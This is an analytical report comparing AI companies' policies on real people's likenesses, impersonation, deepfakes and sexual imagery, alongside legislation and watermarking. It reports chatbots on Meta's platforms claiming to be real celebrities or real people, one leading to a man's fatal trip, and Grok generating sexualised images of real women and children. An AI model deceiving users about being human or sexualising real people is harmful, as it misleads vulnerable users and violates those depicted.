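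Rosenberg's main objection is that OpenAI released the tool first and left families to search the internet for misuse and ask for its removal after the damage was done. Rosenberg's other example shows that celebrities could still appear in the app under an opt-in rule. The boxer and influencer Jake Paul offered his own cameo, jokingly threatened to sue people who used it, and then announced that he was an investor in OpenAI. He claimed more than a billion views in six days.

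### Candidates, children and the dead under current rules

Sora's arrangement for the dead ended with the app in April 2026. OpenAI's remaining likeness clause requires consent but doesn't explain who can give it for someone who has died. The service terms also require "necessary rights", which for an uploaded photograph of a recently dead actor would probably include any that the estate holds. But the consent rule in those terms, read literally, also stops a man from animating a portrait of his late grandmother, because she can't consent. OpenAI probably didn't intend this, and adding a sentence about heirs would fix it.

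Google's complaint form excludes some people. It requires a face scan, which a widow can't pass on her husband's behalf, and its age limit denies a fifteen-year-old the remedy an adult has. SpaceXSI's policy protects the dead only as far as publicity law does, so a dead singer's heirs may have a claim under the policy in one American state but not in another.

OpenAI's usage policies restrict pictures of candidates more by purpose than by subject. They prohibit political campaigning and election interference but set no separate likeness rule for people on a ballot. A campaign would therefore break the rules by using a labelled cartoon of a candidate that a blogger is allowed to publish. The ban on campaigning applies even when the candidate depicted consents. In October 2025, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York released an advertisement with AI scenes showing only Cuomo, driving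 a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. A campaign that made such an advertisement with OpenAI's tools today would violate the ban.

Children get the clearest special treatment, but more of it comes from filters than from likeness clauses. When the 2025 generator launched, OpenAI did not allow edits to photographs of real children, though users could still generate realistic pictures of invented ones. To enforce this, it trained a classifier to label uploads as showing a realistic child, a realistic adult or neither. In a test described in the OpenAI addendum, the classifier recognised 97% of 1,113 realistic pictures of children, but one in five of the pictures it labelled as children showed something else. OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children, so some young-looking adults could not edit their own photographs. That seems a reasonable trade-off, because missing a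 child could let someone edit a real child's photograph. OpenAI later relaxed the rule for Sora.

What the products did in the Tow Center's test of October 2025 differed more than the written rules would suggest:

| Product | Result for fifteen public figures at a protest |
|---|---|
| Grok | Allowed all of them |
| Meta AI | Declined only Taylor Swift |
| Gemini | Allowed several, including Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Taylor Swift |
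| ChatGPT | Allowed about half |
| Sora | Allowed nobody whose cameo the user had not tagged |

The test covered one type of scene, and the companies have since released new models, so the ranking may no longer hold. CJR noted that Gemini had been among the most restrictive products until Google released a new image model that month. Google's usage policy, which dates from December 2024, did not change, so someone who followed only the policy would have missed one of the year's larger changes in how Google treated public figures.

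### Free expression and the performers' reply

Broad bans on depicting real people also stop legitimate speech. Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025), writing for a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, argue that American regulation should focus on "real, direct, and imminent harms". Political and artistic speech lie at the core of the First Amendment. When a law restricts speech because of its content, the government usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest in the least restrictive way. Fraud and defamation fall outside this protection. A law against depicting ministers would probably be struck down because it would also ban political cartoons, but a narrower law against defrauding voters with a fake minister would probably be upheld.

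The First Amendment restrains governments, so OpenAI is free to refuse any picture. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues nevertheless apply a similar standard to companies. Their think tank's 2024 review of six AI systems found that broad, vague usage policies often led to undue restrictions on speech, and an April 2025 update found some models more open. Courts also haven't settled whether a model's output is speech. In 2025, a federal judge in a case against Character.AI declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive it.

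Performers reply that they earn a living from their face, voice and manner, and that a realistic replica, unlike a cartoon, can replace them in that work. Cranston spoke of a "personal and professional right" to manage copies of himself. On this view, requiring consent is more like requiring payment for work than like censorship.

Free-speech advocates have the better case on politicians and news, and performers have the better case on films and advertisements, where the copy replaces paid work. The two sides conflict over realistic clips of entertainers that people make for fun, which Sora produced in large numbers. Performers seem to have the better argument there too. A consent rule for realistic video would restrict relatively little speech, because people could still mock Cranston in a drawing, an article or an obvious caricature. The same rule would restrict more speech if it covered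 a serving minister, because realistic footage of her may be a way of commenting on how she governs.

### Legislation in late 2026

The US NO FAKES Act (Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe) would give everyone a federal right over realistic copies of their voice and appearance. According to S&P Global, people and companies would be liable for distributing an unauthorised replica, and platforms would be liable for hosting one they know is unauthorised. The bill exempts some replicas on First Amendment grounds. It would override future state laws on digital replicas but leave existing ones in place.

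The bill could give the families of dead people a legal claim, whereas Sora gave them a request form. Particle.news' *Senate Judiciary Panel Clears No Fakes Act* (2026) reports that the right could pass to heirs and last up to 70 years after death. Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* describes a new exclusion, meant to limit the damage to scholarship, for non-profit libraries, archives and accredited educational institutions acting without any commercial purpose.

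Those exceptions haven't satisfied the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In *Tell Congress*, Trendacosta (2026) argues on the group's behalf that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of addressing the real privacy harms. The concern is plausible because a platform that receives a complaint about a parody risks liability if it wrongly leaves the video up but loses very little if it wrongly removes it. Under the revised bill, the person who posted the video can file a counter-notice, but this helps only people who know about the option and have time to argue.

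The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. Hollywood, the recording industry and large technology firms supported it. But Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on 30 September, Raw Story reported in *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Americans therefore still depend on the mixture of state laws.

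Denmark's bill, which Stampe introduced on 8 October 2026, also protects everyone regardless of fame. It would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance or voice without consent and give artists similar protection for their performances. Stampe wants platforms to remove unlawful imitations quickly and hopes the law can take effect at the new year. Because the ban concerns sharing, a realistic fake that stays on its maker's computer would apparently be lawful, although OpenAI's service terms are stricter on this point.

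The Danish bill deals with public figures through an exception for satire, parody and political or social criticism. These stay lawful unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The exception avoids Jang's problem of deciding who is important enough, but somebody still has to decide what counts as satire. Stampe leaves that to the courts and concedes that it will be difficult. A court can hear both sides and publish its reasons, which an image filter doesn't do, but it takes months, and by then most of a disputed video's audience will have seen it.

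British law doesn't yet recognise "personality rights". An open letter from the actors' union Equity urges the government to introduce them against unauthorised deepfakes, Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) reported on 30 November. The signatories include Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and Ian McKellen, who can get a minister's attention in a way that Daniel can't. If the government agrees, the drafting will determine whether the new right protects only people whose faces have commercial value or also gives a London office worker roughly the protection that one in Berlin already has.

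## Impersonation, role-play and written claims

Suppose three of Daniel's colleagues use a text model in ways that involve him. One has it draft an email to payroll, signed "Daniel", asking for his salary to go to a new bank account. Another builds a humorous chatbot for the farewell party that answers questions as Daniel. The third asks for a post saying Daniel lost his job for stealing laptops, though he never stole any.

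The three cases do different kinds of harm, though people might call all of them impersonation. The email's writer poses as Daniel, which fools the payroll office and costs Daniel a month's pay. The party chatbot plays him openly and fools nobody, so his only likely complaint is that nobody asked his permission. The post makes a false statement about him, and it would do the same damage if the colleague signed it with her own name.

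An output that openly role-plays a real person can also make a harmful claim about them. If a guest asks the party chatbot playing Daniel why he is leaving and it answers that he stole laptops, nobody will think Daniel typed the answer, but some guests may wonder whether it's true.

### Four cases under two rules

A rule against deception and a rule against depicting people without their consent can lead to opposite decisions about the same content. For example, one company might forbid only content that misleads people about whether it is genuine or who is behind it, while another forbids any imitation of a real person who hasn't agreed to it.

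| Case | Rule against deception | Rule against unconsented depiction |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled parody | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Unlabelled parody | Depends on who might believe it | Forbidden |
| Fake endorsement | Forbidden, though a label muddies the answer | Forbidden |
| Chatbot in a dead parent's manner, for private use | Allowed | Forbidden unless the parent agreed while alive |

One example of labelled parody is a realistic video in which a government minister announces compulsory afternoon naps, with "AI parody" on screen throughout. The first company allows it because anyone who reads the label won't be misled, but the second forbids it because the minister hasn't agreed to it.

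Without the label, the first company has to guess how viewers will react. Most adults would laugh at compulsory naps, but fewer would laugh at a small rise in the pension age, even though the comedian who made both clips may think the jokes are equally obvious.

The fake endorsement is an advertisement in which the minister recommends an investment fund she has never heard of. Both companies forbid it, but a label creates a difficulty for the first company. Even if the video is accurately labelled as synthetic, viewers may be deceived into believing the endorsement, because some celebrities do agree to AI versions of themselves, as Jake Paul did on Sora.

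In the last case, a woman gives a text model her late mother's messages and asks it to reply as her mother would. She knows she is talking to a model, so there's no deception. Her mother can't consent, so the second company's rule forbids the chatbot, however much comfort it brings. That seems too strict for something one person uses in private. The first company's rule would allow it, but would also let her publish the chatbot under her mother's name, as long as she labelled it, even if her siblings objected.

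The first rule protects the audience and the second protects the person imitated, so a company that adopts only one leaves the other party unprotected. OpenAI has put versions of both in separate documents, as its consent clauses show.

### What the companies prohibit

OpenAI's usage policies of 20 November 2026 address deception in two places. The likeness clause covers uses that "could confuse authenticity", a test that depends on the likely effect, so a user's good intentions don't help. The ban on impersonation is in a separate part that forbids using the services to "manipulate or deceive people". In that context, impersonation most naturally means passing oneself off as someone else, so the party chatbot should be allowed. The laptop post falls under a separate ban on defamation.

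The policies don't address parody or list labels as a defence. A comedian has to infer from their use of the word "confuse" that a label probably helps.

SpaceXSI's policy of 14 August 2026 prohibits "deceptively impersonating a real person", which does not rule out open role-play. It also prohibits fabricated endorsements and signatures, defamatory depictions, and portraying a person "in a false light". In American privacy law, false light means publicising a highly offensive false impression of someone, even one that doesn't damage their reputation. A convincing fake picture of a man at a rally for a party he despises might qualify.

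Like OpenAI's policy, this one has no exception for parody. It also prohibits "not being transparent regarding your use of AI", which could cover the unlabelled clip of the minister even if nobody believed it. The examples that follow are phishing, fake accounts and passing off one company's service as another's, so SpaceXSI probably didn't intend the clause to apply to comedians.

Of these companies, only Google writes disclosure into the prohibition itself. Its generative AI policy of December 2024 bans impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", so both conditions must be met. A comedian who forgets to disclose an impersonation doesn't break this clause unless she also meant to deceive people. The clause arguably doesn't cover a fraudster who does disclose it, although Google bans scams elsewhere in the policy.

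Anthropic's usage policy, in the version that took effect in September 2025, prohibits presenting Claude's output as a human's work or using it to convince people that they are talking to a human. This rule would cover a chatbot that pretended to be Daniel himself typing, or an invented colleague called Susan, but not one that introduced itself as "AI Daniel". The policy also bans misleading information about a person, which covers the laptop post.

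The wording of each clause affects whether the unlabelled clip about the pension age is a violation. The clip probably violates OpenAI's clause because it is realistic and plausible, but whether it violates Google's depends on the comedian's motives.

A rule about purpose mostly works after a complaint, when a reviewer can look at the account and the caption, because an image filter can estimate how realistic a clip looks but not why someone wants it. A rule about effect works earlier, but it holds a comedian responsible if even the most gullible viewer is fooled. OpenAI could reduce that problem by asking what a reasonable viewer would think, but it would still have to guess where the clip will appear, since the same video may be an obvious joke on a comedy channel and convincing in a family group chat.

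### When a label doesn't help

Google has a stricter rule for advertisements. *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces a note that Google added to its policy on unacceptable business practices. The note prohibits advertisements that use AI to impersonate public figures "even if they disclose that they were generated or edited using AI". Google described the note as a clarification and said that enforcement would not change.

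*AI labels won't save public figure impersonators from Google Ads suspension* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google published the notice on 11 November 2026 and already classed such violations as egregious, which means that it suspends the advertiser's account as soon as it detects one, without a warning. Unlike Google's general AI policy, this policy describes who counts as a public figure, namely anyone famous or well known, including officials, entertainers, athletes, influencers and prominent business people. Its examples of violations include a singer's picture in fake investment testimonials, an athlete who supposedly sponsors a weight-loss product, and AI videos of YouTubers promoting a get-rich-quick scheme.

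Google therefore treats disclosure as a defence when someone generates the video of the minister, but not when the same person pays to show it as an advertisement. These positions are less inconsistent than they look, because the viewers need different information. Viewers of a parody mainly need to know that the scene never happened, and they can learn that from a label. But a "Made with AI" label on an advertisement doesn't show whether the minister recommends the fund, which is what its viewers need to know. A fraudster would also willingly add the label if it kept the account open.

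A more honest label would read "the minister has not endorsed this fund". That would remove the deception, but the advertiser would still be using her face to attract attention without asking or paying her, which is the wrong that publicity law addresses. Few advertisers would want such a label, because it would largely defeat the purpose of the advertisement.

Google's rule may cover too much. Rijo points out that the notice doesn't mention parody, or advertisers who have the public figure's permission. A sportswear company that pays a runner for the right to animate her is probably safe, because "impersonate" suggests pretence and the policy's examples involve missing permission or false claims. But the penalty is immediate suspension, so even a small risk matters. A charity that wants to promote a satirical video of the minister has even less guidance. Google could fix both problems by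 adding two sentences.

The policy also wouldn't cover a fake testimonial from "Daniel, who works in accounts", since Daniel isn't famous. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published a day before Google's notice, protect him better. They apply to advertisers who generate advertisements with OpenAI's tools, and they prohibit an unauthorised "digital replica, voice, likeness, endorsement, or representation of another person". Separate clauses forbid impersonation, false suggestions of sponsorship and deceptive synthetic media. A label can satisfy the rules against deception, but the advertiser would still need Daniel's consent.

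These terms also make the advertiser responsible for advertisements it may never have seen, including the accuracy of any testimonial or endorsement in them. OpenAI's tools can apply generated versions of an advertisement to a campaign automatically, depending on the settings, and can tailor them to a user's conversation. If the tool invents a satisfied customer who resembles a real one, the advertiser may struggle to discover the mistake before that customer does.

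### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

Visible labels are easy to understand but can easily be cropped out, so developers also use provenance signals that software can read. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) describes the two main types.

The first is signed metadata, usually in the format set by C2PA, an industry coalition on content provenance. When a generator makes a picture, it attaches a record of which tool made it. It also calculates a short code from the picture's contents and signs the record and the code with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can then use software to check the signature against a list of trusted signers. If someone repaints part of the picture or edits the record, the check fails.

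Removing the record is much easier than forging it. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that social networks often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. Software then can't distinguish the picture from any other without a record.

The second type is an invisible watermark, which the generator puts in the picture itself. Google's version, SynthID, makes small changes to the pixels that people can't see but a detector can find. The watermark remains when the metadata is lost, but finding it requires the right detector. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that Google offered a related detection tool openly, whereas Meta did not share the model needed to find its watermark. An outsider who finds no watermark can't conclude that a picture is genuine, because the picture may come from a generator that adds none or one whose watermark the outsider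 can't read.

SpaceXSI prohibits users from removing embedded watermarks and provenance metadata. OpenAI's service terms forbid customers of its Prompt-to-Voice feature from intentionally removing its indicators of AI origin. These rules are useful against someone who removes the marks deliberately, but they don't bind a third party who forwards a screenshot.

Even a perfect provenance signal would show only how someone made the content, not whether the person depicted agreed to it. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that every Sora video contained C2PA metadata. An investigator with the original file of an unauthorised Bryan Cranston clip could have shown that it came from Sora, but the metadata would have looked the same if Cranston had agreed to it. Developers could add a record of consent to the signed metadata, at least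 where the person has verified their identity, as Google's avatar users do. That would help a platform tell a licensed advertisement from a fake one, which a general AI label can't do.

### European labelling duties

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices legal duties. Under Article 50, companies that provide generative AI systems must mark outputs in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. Those who use such a system to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The Act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

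This is close to OpenAI's phrase "confuse authenticity" and leads to similar results. The realistic video about naps needs a disclosure, and the cartoon of the minister probably doesn't. For evidently satirical or artistic works, the Act allows a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work, so the comedian needn't cover the minister's face with a warning. The label satisfies Article 50 whether or not the minister agreed, because the article is only a rule against deception. National law, such as Germany's rules on recognisable images, governs consent.

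Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the machine-readable mark, but it proposed no such delay for disclosing deepfakes. The marking deadline for older generators is therefore the one in the amended Act.

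The duties have gaps that matter for ordinary people. Rijsbosch and colleagues read the Act as placing no duties on end users, so a coworker who makes a fake of Daniel for fun wouldn't have to label it. The duties also apply to finished systems, such as an app or a website, and not to the underlying model, so a developer that publishes only a model has no marking duty under Article 50. A free, open-source app isn't exempt.

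Before the duties began, Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking at 38% and adequate deepfake labelling at 8%. The 8% figure depends partly on a strict reading of the law. The researchers counted a disclosure only if it was visible in the image itself, since a notice beside the picture in an app disappears when someone shares the file. That reading seems right for likeness, because the people a fake might fool are rarely the ones who generated it, though a company with a clear notice on its own website would understandably find it unfair.

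The figures date from 2025 or earlier, when marking was voluntary, so they show how little marking developers chose to do but not how many generators comply now. The researchers suggest one reason is that many customers want pictures with no sign of AI in them. Large developers also have an incentive to add watermarks, because models can get worse when they train on AI-generated pictures and a watermark helps a developer keep its own output out of its training data.

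### Meta's celebrity chatbots

Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's platforms hosted dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used celebrities' names and likenesses without permission. The celebrities included Taylor Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Users had built many of the bots with Meta's tool, but a Meta employee had made at least three, two of them Taylor Swift "parodies". During several weeks of testing, the bots often sent messages insisting that they were the real stars. They made sexual advances and suggested meeting in person, and some produced intimate pictures of the people they imitated.

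Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, told Reuters that the company's rules prohibited direct impersonation but allowed celebrity bots if they carried a parody label. Some of the bots Reuters found had no label. Stone blamed the pictures of celebrities in lingerie on Meta's failure to enforce its policies. Meta deleted about a dozen of the bots, both labelled and unlabelled, shortly before the story appeared.

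Meta's distinction between impersonation and parody is reasonable in principle, and is roughly the difference between the email to payroll and the party chatbot. But it depends on the bot continuing to behave like a parody. A bot labelled "parody" that writes "I'm really Taylor" has moved from playing her to passing itself off as her. The user reads that claim in the conversation, while the label may be on a profile page they saw once, weeks earlier.

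Earlier the same month, Reuters had reported the death of a cognitively impaired man in his seventies from New Jersey. He had exchanged romantic messages with "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona developed from an earlier one the company had created with Kendall Jenner. The chat carried notices that the messages came from AI, but the bot told him it was real and gave him an address. He fell on his way to meet it and later died of his injuries. The persona did not claim to be Jenner, so this isn't a case of celebrity impersonation. But it is strong evidence that people may believe a chatbot's messages over the notice, and those least able to weigh the two are most at risk.

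"Parody" was also a poor description of most of these bots. A parody comments on its target, usually by exaggeration. A Taylor Swift bot that flirts with strangers uses her appeal without commenting on her. In the Reuters report, Stanford law professor Mark Lemley doubted that the bots would qualify for the exception in California's publicity law for works that create something entirely new. A rule against depicting people without their consent would have required Meta to remove all of the bots. If Meta had instead applied a rule against deception to messages as well as profiles, it would have had to remove any bot that claimed to be the real person, including those labelled as parody.

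The case also shows a limit of rules that bind only users. Someone who builds a Taylor Swift bot may write a two-line description and never tell the bot to claim to be real. The false claim then comes from the model, in a conversation the builder doesn't see, so preventing it is mainly the developer's job.

### What developers ask of their models

A model specification could help here. The one OpenAI published on 29 October 2026 has honesty and transparency among its five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the previous version and judged the two similar in philosophy and practice. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Open role-play of a real person is a difficult case because the model has to be honest and also go along with a harmless joke, and whether the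 joke is harmless may depend on facts about Daniel that the model doesn't have.

A model can't detect most impersonation. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since superseded, said that violations such as spam and scams are "about how content is used after it is generated". A request for a payroll email from Daniel is ordinary if Daniel makes it, but the model can't verify who is typing.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, deals more directly with what Meta's bots did wrong. Its honesty rules apply to sincere statements, so Claude isn't lying when it speaks in character in a role-play the user set up. But Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know. A Claude-based Taylor Swift bot could therefore speak as Swift in the first person, but it would have to break character if a user sincerely asked whether she was real.

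This rule is a better safeguard than a label because it applies when the user is in doubt. But it works only if the user asks and the model recognises that the question is sincere, which is hard an hour into a role-play. In the New Jersey case, the bot would have needed to disclose that it was software without being asked, at the latest when it proposed a meeting. The rule also does little for Swift, who might object just as much to a flirtatious bot that admits to being software.

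The rules on private information are stricter. The 2025 Spec barred the model from giving out private or sensitive information about people, even if it was available online. For example, the model should provide a mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal mobile number. This was a root-level rule, meaning that neither users nor businesses could override it, so the model should also have refused if a user asked it to play the mayor and then asked for "your" mobile number. Mowshowitz reports that the current version puts more emphasis on exposing private personal information as a reason for root-level rules.

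The 2025 version let the model reorganise private information that users supplied, for example by turning an alumni directory into a table of names, class years and phone numbers, but did not let it add any. A chatbot that uses someone's private letters to write new sentences in their style goes further, because it is meant to add to what they wrote.

Neither the Spec nor any filter can reliably identify defamation, because whether a statement is defamatory usually depends on whether it's true. The 2025 Spec listed inaccurate and damaging information about a person as one of the mistakes a model might make while trying to help. That describes a model that wrongly says Daniel was convicted of theft when someone asks who he is, but it fits less well when a colleague supplies the false claim. An August 2026 update is relevant to that case because it clarified how models should handle false or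 unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). A model that questioned the claim about the laptops before writing the post would help an honest colleague who had believed a rumour, but a dishonest colleague would just insist that the claim was true.

The October 2026 Spec also discusses a user who might later regret sending an angry email. In the passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, the model may mention the possible regret but should not treat its guess about the user's later feelings as the user's decision. This is sensible advice for an email to one's landlord. For a post that accuses a named person of theft, it gives too little weight to Daniel, who is affected but isn't part of the conversation. Other parts of the Spec, such as the value of minimising harm, would have to account for his interests.

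Only use will show how closely OpenAI's products follow the new Spec, as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) points out.

### Sexual fiction about real people

The rules on sexual fiction about real people are less clear than the rules on sexual pictures. OpenAI's current usage policies prohibit "non-consensual intimate content". "Content" is broader than "imagery", so the clause could cover an explicit short story about a real actress, but the policies don't mention fiction. The 2025 Spec told the model not to write erotica by default, whoever the characters were. It also said that OpenAI was exploring an adult mode with "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. People normally use "deepfake" for pictures, video or sound, so it is unclear whether that line would cover written fiction.

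SpaceXSI prohibits "depicting likenesses of persons in a pornographic manner" but doesn't define "likeness", so it is unclear whether the ban covers a sexually explicit story about a real person. It does if a name and a written description count as a likeness, but not if a likeness has to be something people can see or hear.

Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans all sexually explicit content, and Character.AI bans obscene and pornographic content, so neither needs a separate rule for explicit content about real people. These bans are easy to apply, but they also stop novelists from using the services to write explicit scenes about invented adults. A company that wants to allow adult fiction needs a specific rule about real people. It could reasonably forbid explicit stories about anyone identifiable, because readers lose very little if the author has to change the names.

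OpenAI's principles for users under 18, added in December 2025, require the model to refuse sexualised immersive role-play with them, so the rule applies whether the model is asked to play a real pop star or an invented character.

### Chatbots of the dead

In October 2024, Drew Crecente discovered that someone outside the family had made a Character.AI chatbot with the name and yearbook photograph of his daughter Jennifer, whom a former boyfriend had murdered in 2006. Character.AI removed the bot and said that it broke the company's policy against impersonation.

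Character.AI was plainly right to remove the bot, but deception is an odd reason for doing so. The site displayed warnings that its characters weren't real, and few users would have thought they were talking to a woman who had been dead for 18 years. The removal was right because a stranger had used her name and face without asking anyone who loved her. In effect, Character.AI used its impersonation rule to enforce a rule about consent. It did so only after her father came across the bot himself, and the site has also hosted many unauthorised bots of living celebrities.

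The daughter with her late mother's messages is in a much better position, because she has a close connection to the person imitated and nobody else sees the result. Any risk is mainly to her. In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section to its Model Spec that discourages language likely to increase isolation or emotional reliance on the model. A bot that writes "don't go yet, I've missed you" in her mother's style comes close to such language, even though her mother might have written the same thing. A developer could let the role-play continue and have the model avoid lines that press her to stay.

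The bot might also make claims about people who are still alive. If the daughter asks why her mother stopped speaking to Uncle Peter, the bot has no memory of what happened and will probably invent something plausible, perhaps that he took money from their parents. She knows that a model wrote the answer, but she may still half believe it because it sounds like her mother and the messages she uploaded do contain an argument about money. Neither a label nor her mother's consent would protect Peter. The model would have to say that it doesn't know, breaking character if necessary.

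## Sexual and intimate depictions

Developers agree more about explicit pictures of real people than about any other use of a likeness. OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI prohibit them when the person shown hasn't consented, and Anthropic bans sexually explicit content whoever it shows. All four also forbid sexual content involving children.

Developers' policies differ much more on sexual images that aren't explicit than on explicit ones. Non-explicit images were a large part of the biggest scandal so far, in which Grok, the chatbot from SpaceX's AI division, posted an estimated three million sexualised images on the social network X in eleven days.

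### Three edits of one photograph

Suppose the colleague with Daniel's photograph makes three more edits without asking him. In the first, Daniel is on the summit in swimming trunks. In the second, he is clothed but lying across a hotel bed, gazing suggestively at the camera. In the third, he is naked and having sex.

| Wording | Trunks on the summit | Clothed on the bed | Explicit picture |
|---|---|---|---|
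| OpenAI: "non-consensual intimate content" | Probably allowed | Unclear | Prohibited |
| Google: intimate imagery without consent | Probably allowed | Unclear | Prohibited |
| SpaceXSI: "in a pornographic manner" | Allowed | Probably allowed | Prohibited |
| SpaceXSI: "intimate or sexual context" | Probably allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| X's filter of January 2026: "revealing clothing such as bikinis" | Probably blocked | Probably not blocked | Blocked |

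OpenAI's usage policies don't define "intimate". The word plainly covers nudity and sex, and it probably covers underwear. It is harder to say whether it covers the hotel bed picture, which encourages viewers to think about Daniel sexually but shows nothing he would normally hide. Google's wording is unclear in the same way.

"Pornographic" is a narrower term. Few people would call a picture of a fully clothed man pornographic, whatever his pose, so a policy that uses only this word doesn't clearly prohibit the second picture.

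SpaceXSI added the broader phrase "intimate or sexual context" for edits of real people. This phrase fits the harm better than the other wordings because a reviewer can consider the whole scene. An image of someone in swimming trunks is unremarkable if they are on a mountain but could be sexual if they are on a bed. However, a filter has to make the same judgement in a second or two, and reasonable reviewers might disagree about whether the bed image is sexual.

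The phrase "revealing clothing" comes from X's announcement of a filter, not from a usage policy. X presumably chose it because a classifier can learn to recognise a bikini fairly reliably. But a rule about clothes misses a sexualised picture of a fully dressed person on a bed, and it blocks a swimwear shop from changing the colour of swimming trunks in photos of its own model.

Daniel might laugh at the picture of himself in trunks, but a woman whose critics answer her posts with pictures of her in a bikini is much less likely to. The insult is sexual whatever the background. Because the sexual meaning comes from how people use the picture, only the phrase about clothing clearly covers this case.

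### Whether consent changes the answer

If Daniel agrees to all three pictures, OpenAI's clause no longer applies, because the content is consensual. With his express consent, the edit can also satisfy section 6 of the service terms. ChatGPT may still refuse to make the explicit picture, since its 2025 image generator already had filters against erotic edits.

Google's clause on intimate imagery also depends on consent, but its policy separately bans content made for pornography or sexual gratification, so it probably prohibits the explicit picture even if Daniel agrees to it. Anthropic's policy prohibits the picture whether or not he agrees, because it bans all sexually explicit content.

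SpaceXSI's policy is the hardest to interpret on this point. Its clauses on undressing and pornography don't mention consent, but they appear as examples under a general ban on violating anyone's privacy or publicity rights. A user could argue that the examples don't apply when the person depicted freely agreed to the picture, because that person's rights weren't violated. SpaceXSI could reply that the listed acts always count as violations. Users couldn't make this argument under the January 2025 policy, which listed pornographic depiction as a separate offence. When the company moved that line under the privacy heading, it may have accidentally loosened the rule.

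A false claim of consent also does more harm with a sexual image than with a farewell card. A flat ban is easier to enforce, since a filter needs to examine only the picture. It also excludes consenting adults, such as a couple who want a private picture of themselves or a performer who sells explicit pictures of herself. That seems acceptable in a general-purpose chatbot. A company that wants to serve those adults should at least require the person shown to record a live face check, as Google does for its avatars, rather than accept a ticked box.

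No form of consent can make a sexual picture of a child acceptable.

### The first two weeks of the Grok scandal

When the scandal began, Grok's developer was still called xAI and also owned X. xAI's policy of 2 January 2025 prohibited pornographic likenesses, the sexualisation of children, and violations of privacy or publicity rights. It didn't mention undressing people or editing their photographs.

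In *Grok's 'Spicy' AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, published in 2025, the American anti-sexual-violence organisation RAINN had warned about a feature that made sexual videos.

Users on X can ask Grok's public account to alter a picture, and at the time it posted the results publicly. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in real photographs, mostly women, and to put them in bikinis or sexual poses. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images between then and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

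Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others seemed to be ordinary users. On 5 January, one posted "Immediately delete this" about a sexualised picture of herself. The next day X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement on the site without mentioning the images.

Grok also sexualized photographs of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes a user who had it turn a child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* had already noted on 2 January 2026 that such pictures apparently broke xAI's own policy.

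In depicting children, the product plainly did what the written rule prohibited. The rules on adults were less clear. An explicit picture of a woman broke the pornography clause, but a bikini edit probably didn't, and whether it violated her privacy depended on local law. The scandal therefore resulted partly from a failure to enforce a rule and partly from a rule so narrow that better enforcement of the 2025 text would still have left many of the bikini pictures online.

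### The paywall and the block

On 9 January (8 January according to Conger and colleagues), xAI limited image generation and editing through Grok's X account to paying subscribers. The theory was that users with card details on file would be easier to identify. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the British government's reply that the company had turned making unlawful images into "a premium service". Ashley St. Clair, a commentator who has a child with Musk, had found sexualised pictures of herself on X. She said many of the accounts targeting her already had paid verification.

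The critics were right that a subscription isn't a safeguard. Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, pointed out that it could help identify an offender only after the image had been made. But Conger and colleagues found that the change sharply reduced the number of images, so it helped even if it was the wrong remedy.

On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of "real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The block applied to paying users too. X evidently meant edits that put people in such clothing, though its wording literally covers photographs of people already wearing it.

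The block had two large gaps. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that X blocked edits of photographs in every country but blocked newly generated pictures of real people in revealing clothing only where such pictures are illegal. A model can draw a famous singer from her name, so she had less protection than Daniel in any country without a law against such pictures.

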